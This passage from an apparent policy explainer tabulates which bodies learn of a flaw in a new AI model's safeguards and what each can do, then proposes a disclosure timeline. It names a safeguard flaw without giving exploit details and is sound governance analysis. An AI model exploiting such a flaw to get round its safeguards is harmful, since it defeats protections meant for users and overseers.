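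| EU AI Office | Officials, from the safety report around the time of release | Yes, they can demand documents and test the model | They can restrict the model in Europe | Perhaps a published summary |
| White House review | Federal officials, who may already have the model | Yes, with secret tests | Unclear, because the framework is secret | No |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer, if the full report includes the flaw | Yes, with enough access | It can publish a warning | Yes, possibly after a delay |
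| Public report | Everyone, on release day | Yes, by trying the model | They can complain, sue or stop buying | Yes |

Only the safety committee can clearly stop the release, and it depends on the lab's managers to tell it about the flaw. Rivals can protect their own users, a cloud partner can keep the model off its platform, and an outside reviewer can make it embarrassing for the lab to go ahead.

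A sensible lab would tell the committee on the day it confirmed the result and warn its rivals within the week. It would tell its cloud partner before the partner started advertising the model. If the committee delayed the release, the lab could immediately announce that it had found a serious flaw in the safeguards, without saying how to exploit it. It could publish the method of exploiting it once its rivals had fixed their own models, and outside researchers could then check whether the repair worked.
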